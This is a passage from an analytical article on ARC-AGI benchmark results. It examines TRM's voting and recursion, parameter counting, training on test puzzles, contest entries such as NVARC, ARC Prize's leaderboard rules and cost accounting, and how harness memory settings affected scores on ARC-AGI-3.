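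McGovern also tested an approach N8 Programs had suggested for HRM, which was to keep the trained network's weights fixed and fit only a new identifier to each new puzzle. This approach scored close to zero. The weights had to change as well, so any general skill TRM learns from earlier puzzles is not enough by itself to solve new ones.

Even on the public tasks, the same recipe gives different results from one training run to the next. On ARC-AGI-2, Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 7.8%, ARC Prize 6.2%, McGovern 10%, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) 9.7%. McGovern and ARC Prize used four updates of z per round instead of six, in McGovern's case by accident because the published code had changed. That setting cannot explain the spread, because their two scores are the furthest apart. The range of nearly four points is wider than TRM's published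 lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the vote adds

Roye-Azar and colleagues measured how much the vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle contributes, using ARC Prize's retrained network and the 400 public evaluation tasks. The network solved 117 puzzles (29.25%) with a single pass over the unaltered puzzle and 160 (40.00%) with the full vote.

Both figures count one submitted answer per puzzle, but the comparison table allows two, so neither belongs in the table as it stands. Still, voting accounted for a quarter of the score. The result without voting is still impressive, because a very small network wrote out whole grids correctly for more than a quarter of the puzzles in a single pass.

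Comparing the 29.25% with o3-mini-high's 34.5% may not be fair, because the first score excludes voting and we don't know whether the second does. In a mid-2025 article, ARC Prize listed parallel sampling with a vote among the techniques that AI companies build into their reasoning systems, and said that outsiders cannot be sure which systems use which techniques. When ARC Prize tested the preview of o3, OpenAI told it to set a number of samples as well as a level of reasoning effort.

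One could instead give the language models the same 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. At ARC Prize's prices, this would cost tens of dollars per puzzle for DeepSeek R1 and hundreds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a much smaller vote would probably be enough. ARC Prize found that HRM came close to its best score with 30 versions, and McGovern saw little difference between 256 and 512 votes for TRM. A vote over a few dozen versions would be affordable with some of the cheaper language models and would make the comparison much fairer.

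### Little gain from repeated passes

Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes TRM's ability to recursion, meaning repeated passes through one small network. Roye-Azar and colleagues tested this by reading out the network's answer after each recursion step, using the full vote each time. The network scored 38.25% after the first step, 40.50% after the fourth, and still 40.50% after the sixth, so in use this TRM is close to a single-pass system.

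Recursion may still be useful, because training with many passes may teach the network to get the answer nearly right on the first pass, as ARC Prize found for HRM. Roye-Azar and colleagues allow for this, and they tested only one trained network on one benchmark. The number of passes made a large difference on Sudoku, where Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 73.7% with few recursions in each improvement step and 87.4% with more, although those figures come from separately trained networks.

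mvakde is more sceptical, having reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 with an ordinary transformer and no recursion. On mvakde's account, the only confirmed benefit of recursion is that it adds computation without adding traffic to and from the chip's memory. That is a real engineering advantage, but a much smaller claim than a new way of reasoning.

In the tests by Roye-Azar and colleagues, voting added about 11 points to the score and the later recursion steps added about 2. Giving the model wrong identifiers reduced the score to zero.

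### Size, memory and a weak language-model baseline

Jolicoeur-Martineau says that TRM has less than 0.01% of the parameters of the language models it beats. Of the three models named, readers can check this only against DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed the sizes of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TRM's 7 million parameters are about 0.001% of R1's 671 billion.

But the count of seven million parameters leaves out the identifier table. That table has 512 numbers for each of 1,000 versions of 1,000 puzzles, or 512 million in total, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* concludes that TRM really has more than 500 million parameters. This is about 0.08% of DeepSeek R1's parameter count, which is still very small but eight times the stated limit. McGovern tried to shrink the table by giving all versions of a puzzle one shared entry plus a code for the alteration.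 The resulting networks did worse, so the full table contributes to performance.

mvakde suggests a sensible label, 7 million "active" weights, because each pass uses the network and just one row of the table. How one counts can decide a ranking by itself. mvakde, in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, describes a model that scores 28% with 28 million trained parameters, and claims more than ten times as much accuracy per parameter as TRM or HRM. By the advertised sizes TRM would win that contest easily, with over six points per million parameters against one. With the table included, TRM gets less than a tenth of a point per million, and mvakde's claim is right.

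For speed and memory, Roye-Azar and colleagues compared TRM with Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on one of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| | TRM | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 2.4 GB | 6.1 GB |
| Time per answer | 31.9 milliseconds | 4,170 milliseconds |
| ARC-AGI-1, single pass | 29.25% | about 2.15% |

TRM is about 130 times faster because it fills in the whole grid at once, while a language model writes its answer piece by piece. Producing 1,000 answers one after another would take TRM about 32 seconds and Llama almost 70 minutes. This speed makes such a large vote practical. TRM's memory advantage is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, probably because of the table, whose half a billion numbers take up about 2 GB at four bytes each. The network alone would need less than 0.03 GB.

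The accuracy row is much weaker evidence. Roye-Azar and colleagues call their Llama baseline naive and say it does not represent the best language-model systems. They trained it briefly on the original training tasks, without augmentation, step-by-step reasoning or per-task training, while TRM had all 1,000 versions of every puzzle and the demonstration pairs of the test tasks. According to their own account of the setup, ARC Prize had trained the TRM network with heavy augmentation. This contradicts the claim in their discussion that the two training regimes were comparable and limited to unaltered examples.

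They trained another TRM on unaltered examples only, but stopped after 0.3% of the normal schedule, when it scored 0.38%. That is too early to tell how well it would do if fully trained. Akyürek's team took a language model the same size as Llama 3 8B, trained it on each puzzle, and scored 62.8% on the same public tasks. Most of the 27-point gap in the table could therefore come from preparation.

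### Follow-ups in 2026

In 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau returned to the problem of choosing among many answers, working with Amin Sghaier and Ali Parviz. TRM has a small extra output that estimates whether its current answer is correct. The original version used this estimate only to save training time. Sghaier and colleagues run many copies of the trained network on a puzzle, add random noise at every improvement step so that the copies diverge, and submit the answer with the highest estimated chance of being correct.

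Choosing by estimate among noisy runs works very well on some puzzles. It raised accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 87.3% to 98.75% without retraining. In N-Queens, where the task is to complete a board so that no queen attacks another, a single run solved 48.1% of the large boards, choosing by estimate among 20 noisy runs solved 75.5%, and majority voting over the same runs solved 43.1%. Voting did poorly because a board can have many valid solutions, so the right answers scatter while the wrong ones are often identical. The reverse is usually true in ARC-AGI.

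On ARC-AGI-2, Sghaier and colleagues kept the vote over altered puzzles and added noisy runs to each version. The score rose from 7.36% to 8.47% with one submitted answer, but stayed at 9.72% with the two answers the benchmark allows. They suspect that the network is poor at distinguishing right ARC answers from wrong ones, which would explain why the older voting method is so hard to replace there.

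The same paper makes a new comparison with language models on 49 pencil puzzles of five types, including Sudoku and Nurikabe. The new version of TRM solved 91.2% of them. The best language model answering a single prompt, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.7%. Even a hypothetical ensemble, credited with every puzzle that any of seven language models solved by any strategy, reached 55.1%.

This comparison is better than the one from 2025. Every system faced the same 49 puzzles, and the gap is far too large to be luck. The systems still differed in preparation, since TRM had trained on more than 7,000 other puzzles of the same five types and the same grid sizes. Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not know whether the language models had trained on similar puzzles. Their cost estimate of $0.001 per attempt for TRM, against $2.91 for Claude, leaves out TRM's training. The result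 is good evidence that a small specialist can be the better tool for a fixed type of puzzle, but it doesn't show much about which system would cope with a type that neither had practised.

### The headlines and the evidence

The Decoder reported in 2025 that TRM outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a fraction of the computing power. *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and said TRM outperformed DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. But Jolicoeur-Martineau's results for Sudoku and mazes do not include Gemini.

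On ARC-AGI, TRM scored in roughly the same range as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro after training on the test puzzles' demonstration pairs. The published scores do not establish that it is better than either model, but scoring in that range is still remarkable for a network that trained for three days on roughly a thousand puzzles.

The evidence is firmer where TRM and HRM trained on the same data and faced the same test. On Sudoku, TRM scored 87.4% and HRM 55.0%, though TRM has about a fifth as many parameters. The test had 423,000 puzzles, so chance cannot explain the difference, and Sghaier and colleagues later reproduced TRM's score almost exactly. TRM's lead on ARC-AGI-1 is less certain. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 44.6% for TRM and 40.3% for HRM, but when ARC Prize retrained TRM, it scored 40%, no better than HRM.

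Training TRM took a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train any large language model, but using it on a single batch of puzzles can still be more expensive. Someone with one batch of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has to pay for the training, and ARC Prize puts the total at $252 for 120 puzzles, or $2.10 each. ARC Prize's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was $0.81 a puzzle, because Google had already paid to train the model. By the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 a puzzle, nearly five times TRM's score at about the same price. The winning contest entry reached 24% on the private tasks for $0.20 a puzzle, using a larger model trained on each task and some components based on TRM.

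## Commercial models and contest entries on the ARC-AGI leaderboard

TRM and HRM could attempt a puzzle only after training on its demonstration pairs. Large general models can attempt one from a prompt, but their developers can still prepare them for ARC-AGI. OpenAI did this with its o3 preview, which scored far higher than earlier general models.

### OpenAI's o3 preview and the o3 it released

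o3 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of it on ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction, the system produced either 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results, with costs it has since revised:

| Samples | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set | Cost per semi-private task |
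|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. With the larger of its two budgets, o3 used about 170 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and scored 12 points higher than with the smaller one. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, so outsiders do not know how it turned 1,024 samples into an answer.

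OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. OpenAI may have made a special version for the test or included the puzzles in the general model's training. Either would be legitimate, but ARC Prize had no version trained without the puzzles to test, so it could not tell how much of the score came from training on them.

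The public release of o3 in April 2025 did not answer that question, because too many things had changed at once. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely. It was also a different model, tuned for chat and able to read images, and it had less computation per question. The 23-point drop from the preview's 75.7% to 53% reflects all of these differences.

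At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given it a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first were to the easier puzzles. By mid-2025, ARC Prize had a usable result of 60.8% for o3 at high effort.

Specialists were still competitive with the preview when combined. According to ARC Prize's December announcement, a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private set, above the preview's 75.7%, though on different puzzles.

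### NVARC, Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq

By late 2025 attention had moved to ARC-AGI-2. These were some of the leading results:

| Entry | Score | Cost per task | Test set | How it was prepared or run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 | private | trained on puzzles, then on each test task |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | semi-private | standard prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | semi-private | standard prompt |
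| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | semi-private | repeated refinement of each answer |

NVARC won the 2025 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants' programs had twelve hours on four L4 chips and no internet connection, so they could not call a commercial model such as Claude or Gemini.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the main model that the NVARC team released. The team started with Qwen3, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, and cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a few markers. As a result, the model can no longer hold a conversation and can write only grids. The team trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic.

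For each test puzzle, the software trains a new set of add-on weights on 128 altered copies of the demonstration pairs. It then searches for probable answers to 16 altered versions of the test input. A candidate grid ranks higher if the search finds it often and if the model also assigns it a high probability in eight further versions. The software submits the two highest-ranked grids as its two attempts.

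NVARC's score in the table comes from the private set, and the others come from the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues used the semi-private set for the standings during the contest and the private set to choose the winners. Nguyen and Trinh say NVARC reported 27.64% on hidden tasks in 2025, which is probably its semi-private result. They also ran the released version unchanged three times on the semi-private set, and it averaged 29.1%.

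That average is only two points below Gemini 3 Pro's score, compared with a gap of seven in the table. With 120 tasks, a score near 30% has a standard error of about four points, so the two scores are too close to rank reliably. Even Claude Opus 4.5's 8.5-point lead over the released NVARC is only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, if the results are treated as independent. The released version is somewhat newer than the contest entry, so part of the rise from 24% may be real improvement.

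Poetiq's harness works with other models too. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes versions built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, one of which cost less than a cent per problem. Poetiq reports that the harness brought Claude Opus 4.5 to about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, at around $60 a task.

A harness can work with different models and still be limited to one domain. Chollet and colleagues call the refinement harnesses they have seen domain-specific, and list them in a separate leaderboard category, "Model Refinements". A refinement loop needs some signal that an answer is getting better. In ARC-AGI, software can provide that signal by checking a proposed rule against the demonstration pairs, but many ordinary tasks have no such check.

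A plain model soon nearly matched Poetiq's harness, which had scored 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task, about a sixteenth of the harness's cost, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Poetiq then applied its harness to GPT-5.2 and announced 75% for under $8 a task. That score was on the public set, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), so the harness may not account for all of the 22-point difference from GPT-5.2's score.

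All of these scores are now far behind the best. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, as of November 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 93.8%. These appear to be semi-private scores, since *Results* also lists the 90.4% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) labels semi-private. Ten entries since June 2026 share the 98.5% score on ARC-AGI-1, so scores on that version no longer distinguish the best models.

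### One model with and without the time limit

The late-2025 entries differed in model, preparation and computing budget all at once. Nguyen and Trinh's study, published in November 2026, gives a better idea of what the budget alone does. One of their models was Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. They ran it on the contest hardware and compared it with ARC Prize's own test on the same 120 semi-private tasks:

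| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | contest limits | 26.81% |
| Original model | no twelve-hour limit (ARC Prize's test) | 42.36% |
| Tuned model, better inference procedure | contest limits | 44.03% |

The limit matters because a reasoning model needs time to produce its reasoning tokens. The contest hardware could generate about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. In ARC Prize's test, the model could use up to about 175,000 tokens per task, or around 120,000 per test grid.

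Nguyen and Trinh had to cut off attempts that ran too long. On public tasks with a cap of 64,000 tokens, the model reached the cap in 168 of 344 attempts, and only 14 of its forced answers were right. When it finished on its own, it was right between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on the length of its reasoning. With a higher cap, of 88,000 tokens for each of two attempts, many hidden tasks got no answer before time ran out, so the score on them fell to 18.89%.

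The time limit could have lowered the original model's score by more than the 15.6 points between its two results. Nguyen and Trinh also served the model differently from ARC Prize, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the limit, but their set-up was probably at least as strong. On the public tasks, where they had no time limit, the original model fully solved 52 tasks in their set-up and 40 in ARC Prize's.

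The tuning contributed little to the recovery. Nguyen and Trinh tuned the model on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. On the public tasks, with the same token cap, the tuned model solved 63 of 172 test grids and the original model solved 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the hidden tasks, the first run with the tuned model scored 28.19%.

The rest of the rise to 44.03% came from changes to how the software ran the tuned model. One change enforced the token cap inside the program that runs the model, which avoided processing the same text twice. Another had the model write a short program after each answer, and the software tested that program on the demonstration pairs. The largest gain, 7 points, came with a new schedule that began a long first attempt at every test grid before allowing any second attempts.

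The final result of 44.03% is also partly lucky, because it is this model's best score among the 189 runs that Nguyen and Trinh made with three models on the same hidden tasks. They say only that it is at the level of ARC Prize's 42.36%, because one run of each is too few to establish a difference of 1.7 points.

### A specialist and general models on the same hardware

Nguyen and Trinh also ran NVARC's model, so their study compares a specialist with general models on unusually fair terms. They gave every system the same 120 semi-private tasks, two attempts per test grid, and twelve hours on the same four chips.

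| System | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, unchanged | 29.1% | mean of 3 |
| NVARC's model after more training and better scheduling | 33.1% | mean of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, original | 26.8% | two runs with the same score |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tuned, with the improved procedure | 44.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a program-checking tool | 56.7% | 1 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a general model with 125 billion parameters. It consists largely of "experts", which are blocks of weights, and uses only a few of them for each token. Nguyen and Trinh removed over 40% of the experts to run more attempts at once, and did no further training. A nearly identical configuration scored 54.4% and 55.3%, so the 56.7% score was not due to luck.

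NVARC's specialist model started slightly ahead of the original Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, although the gap was within the noise. After the team worked on how the general model used its twelve hours, the ranking reversed, and the general model led the best version of the specialist by 11 points.

The comparison equalises hardware, tasks and attempts, but not model size or the effort put into each model. The general models were also no longer pure generalists, because Nguyen and Trinh wrote the surrounding software for ARC-AGI and used ARC puzzles to help decide which experts to keep. Their result shows that a general model can win on a small budget when skilled people adapt it, but not that it would win with a plain prompt.

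More specialised training did not always help. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 synthetic puzzles and checked that each one's examples ruled out a list of similar but wrong rules. A version of NVARC's model trained on these and the real puzzles scored 28.6%, no better than the version the NVARC team released.

### Public puzzles in the training data

Further training on real puzzles raised the average semi-private score of NVARC's model from 29.0% to 31.7%. Nguyen and Trinh used every public puzzle they could, including the 120 public evaluation tasks and their answers. They warn that training on the evaluation tasks "makes local evaluation on them meaningless for this model and all its ...". The hidden tasks remain a valid test.

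Models with similar scores on the public tasks can perform very differently on the hidden ones. Nguyen and Trinh tuned two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, training the later one on reasoning for more of the public evaluation tasks. With one attempt at each of the 172 public test grids, the earlier version solved 62 and the later one 60. In identical runs on the hidden tasks, the earlier version scored 44.03% and the later one 29.03%. Nguyen and Trinh did not establish why, but they suspect that reasoning copied from other models did not suit the later version, or that it took too long to finish its reasoning.

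Developers of commercial models rarely disclose such details. Gemini 3's unprompted use of the correct ARC colours is good evidence that Google's training data contained ARC material, but a model could learn the colour code from discussions of the benchmark without practising on many puzzles. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize says it believes models are now overfitting to both versions of the benchmark. This is plausible, because a reasoning model can adapt what it learned from the public puzzles to hidden ones that resemble them.

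Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest how large the effect is, at least for small models. Training on real puzzles added 2.8 points to the score of NVARC's model, which had already been trained on many similar ones. Nguyen and Trinh also trained Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 mostly synthetic puzzles to give answers directly, without reasoning. It scored 2.1% on the hidden tasks, hardly better than the 1.5% that ARC Prize measured for the original model with reasoning turned off. With reasoning at its highest setting, the original model scored 42.4%.

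These results, and the wide range of scores among recent general models, suggest that exposure alone does not produce a high score. Anyone can download the public puzzles, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. However, these small experiments do not show how much a large company could gain by training a much stronger model on ARC-like puzzles for far longer, rewarding it whenever its reasoning leads to the right grid. Qwen3.8-27B may also have already learned from the public puzzles before Nguyen and Trinh began, in which case more practice would add little.

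### ARC Prize's rules and the reasons for them

ARC Prize deals with these differences partly by labelling them. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates language models that answer directly from reasoning systems and contest entries, and currently calls the contest entries "purpose-built". A reader can learn a good deal from the labels about how a system runs, but not whether a general model has trained on ARC puzzles, so the labels would not distinguish the o3 preview from a model that had never trained on them.

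**Verified and community boards.** The verified leaderboard shows results that ARC Prize obtained itself on hidden tasks. Other entries go on the community leaderboard after a light review. ARC Prize introduced verification because self-reported scores are based on different data and prompts, so they can't be compared directly. The gap between Poetiq's scores of 54% on hidden tasks and 75% on public ones supports this reasoning.

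The community board is much less consistent. Its rules require entries to be general-purpose, yet it lists TRM and HRM, which can only do the puzzles they trained on. Its cost column also seems to mix totals with costs per task. TRM's $252 covers all 120 puzzles, while a harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed at $4. The $4 can hardly be a total, since Gemini 3 Pro without a harness cost $0.81 for a single puzzle.

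ARC Prize allows at most $10,000 for one run on the semi-private tasks, and argues that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. The cap kept the o3 preview's 87.5% score off the leaderboard, because that run cost an estimated $456,000. ARC Prize has given the contest budget as $50 for 120 tasks, so even under the cap, a commercial model's run may cost up to 200 times as much as a contest entry shown on the same chart.

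A dollar cap also depends on price lists. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded that the o3 preview's smaller run on the public tasks cost $6,677. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time, and ARC Prize later substituted o1-pro's price and then o3-pro's. The public-task figure still seems to use o1-pro's price, about $600 per million tokens, while the semi-private figures use $80.

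The run that scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks cost about $2,000 at the original price and $2,680 at the latest price. At o1-pro's price, it would have cost about $20,000, or $200 a task, and exceeded the cap. The same run could therefore qualify or fail depending on when its cost was calculated.

ARC Prize has not kept strictly to the limit either. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two results ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 and $18,817. Both were on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the puzzle benchmarks.

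ARC Prize runs each system once, which saves money and limits how often outside servers see the hidden tasks. It also stops developers from submitting the best of several tries. When Nguyen and Trinh reran nine configurations of NVARC's model without changing them, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. With that much variation, the best of five runs would score about 2.3 points above the average.

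The drawback is that small gaps between scores are weak evidence that one system is better. With the same variation, two systems tested once each would have to differ by about 5.4 points to rule out luck with confidence. Scores near 100% probably vary less, but GPT-6.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon on ARC-AGI-2 by only 1.6 points, or two puzzles.

Commercial models qualify for the verified leaderboard only if they are offered through a service that earns more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize's reason is that companies earning that much face "sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting". A company with many paying customers has good reason to keep its model useful for other tasks, so the rule helps exclude puzzle-solvers presented as general models.

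But commercial pressure does not stop a company from also preparing a general model for the test. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC puzzles, and ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with Gemini 3, deliberately or not. Meeting the threshold is better evidence that a model is broadly useful than that it was not specially prepared for ARC-AGI. The threshold also excludes small developers, whose main alternative is to publish their full solution and hope that ARC Prize selects it for verification.

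**Gaps between public and hidden scores.** For open-source submissions, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are close enough. The permitted gap depends on how well the two sets match:

| Benchmark | Permitted gap | ARC Prize's reason |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | public tasks are easier |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | the two sets are closely matched |
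| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | public tasks are harder |

The limit for ARC-AGI-1 fits the evidence fairly well. In 2024, ARC Prize tested five general models on both sets, and all scored 3 to 7 points higher on the public one. The o3 preview's gaps were 7 points with 6 samples and 4 with 1,024, which is no sign of unusual overfitting to the public evaluation tasks. HRM's nine-point gap would just pass. The 15-point gap for Akyürek's team in 2024 would fail, which is the result the rule should give.

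Three points is too strict for ARC-AGI-2 if ARC Prize applies it literally. Suppose a system has an even chance of solving any task in either set. With 120 tasks in each, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.25/120 + 0.25/120) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

so an honest system would miss the three-point range more than six times in ten. ARC Prize matched the sets by how hard people found them, which should reduce the noise. It probably does not remove most of it, because puzzles that are easy for people can still be hard for AI. In ARC Prize's own test of Qwen3.8-27B, the model passed 40 of the 120 public tasks, or 33%, but scored 42.4% on the semi-private set. Some of that difference comes from partial credit for tasks with several test grids, which the second figure includes.

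The gap rule also cannot detect the kind of exposure that ARC Prize suspects in commercial models. It can catch a system that has memorised the public answers, because the system will do much worse on hidden puzzles. But if training on ARC-like puzzles improves a model's results on both sets equally, the gap stays small. ARC Prize recognises part of this problem in its testing policy, where it warns that a narrowing gap could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked.

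### What cost per task leaves out

The cost of each system depends on which expenses are counted. ARC Prize does not limit the money or computing power used to train a model before the test. Claude Opus 4.5's $2.20 is the retail price of its answers, which may recover some of Anthropic's training costs, but nobody outside the company knows how much. NVARC's $0.20 excludes the cost of making its 3.26 million training samples.

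The $0.20 listed for NVARC does not seem to be a measurement of that entry. Chollet and colleagues give the same figure for all five prize-winning contest entries, and it is close to a $50 budget divided by the 240 hidden tasks in a contest run. If so, the figure is the price of the hardware, and an entry that finished in half the time would have the same listed cost.

A fuller figure would spread the cost of preparation, F, over the number of puzzles solved with it, N, and add the running cost per puzzle, m:

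cost per puzzle = F / N + m

Nguyen and Trinh's 189 runs on the contest hardware would cost about $9,450 at $50 each, excluding training. Spread over the 240 puzzles in a single contest run, that adds $39 a puzzle to the $0.20 cost of running the system. Their system would become cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, only after solving about 4,700 puzzles.

The same formula explains why pretraining seems to disappear from the price of a general model. Its developer can spread F over an enormous number of questions about other subjects, so each ARC puzzle accounts for a tiny share. This accounting is reasonable for a buyer, who pays only the retail price, but it is a poor guide to how efficiently the model learned, because a model with a low price per answer could have had any amount of training.

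Even the human cost depends on what is included. In its o3 announcement, ARC Prize put the cost of paying a person at roughly $5 a task. ARC-AGI-2 testers also received $5 a task, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that they were paid another $115 to $150 for turning up. A tester who solved ten puzzles would have cost at least $16.50 per puzzle, more than half the per-task cost of Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro.

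## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden tasks in one harness and 99.9% on the same tasks in another. The harnesses differed in what information the model could carry over from one move to the next. Neither included advice about the tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles of the earlier versions with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. ARC Prize made 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, and kept only those that at least two of ten human testers finished on first sight. When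 it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best general model scored 0.5%.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and thinking is free. If a person typically needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% on it. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

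The AI could therefore have scored 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest. The score alone doesn't show what share of the games it solved.

The baseline h is the median among people who finished that level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person, which was harder to match. A score of 100% is still hard to reach, because the median excludes people who gave up on the level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

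### What each harness keeps between moves

The Standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". OpenAI described the rest of the procedure in July 2026:

1. The model receives the current grid as text, along with a record of earlier grids and replies.
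2. It reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with an action. It can put notes to itself in the reply.
3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold about 42 grids at most. Games can run much longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a note Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. A model has to keep copying its important notes into new replies, or it loses them along with the old messages. Astra developed a terse shorthand for this. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

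The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, OpenAI's software preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a condensed version (compaction). Astra can return to its earlier thinking without having decided in advance which parts to write down.

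### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize had at first treated low scores in the Standard harness as evidence about the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. It found that they noticed what a key did without working out the general rule, mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and won levels without learning from them. GPT-5.5 also kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

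OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's staff looked through Sol's attempts and concluded that the harness did not keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Sol had only its past actions and brief notes to go on, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

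OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction on. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that retains its conclusions should need less reasoning before each move. OpenAI gave no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

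Forgetting does not explain every failure ARC Prize found. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 often settled on a wrong theory early and stuck with it, and better memory might make that problem worse.

OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings that customers use. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On this view, a harness that discards the reasoning measures a system that hardly anyone uses.

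GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% isn't directly comparable with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because Sol was tested on the public games and Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. Some coverage, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, still presented Sol's score as a win. In the Standard harness, Sol had done considerably better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. If the new settings raised its score by the same factor on both sets, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, well behind Opus 5.

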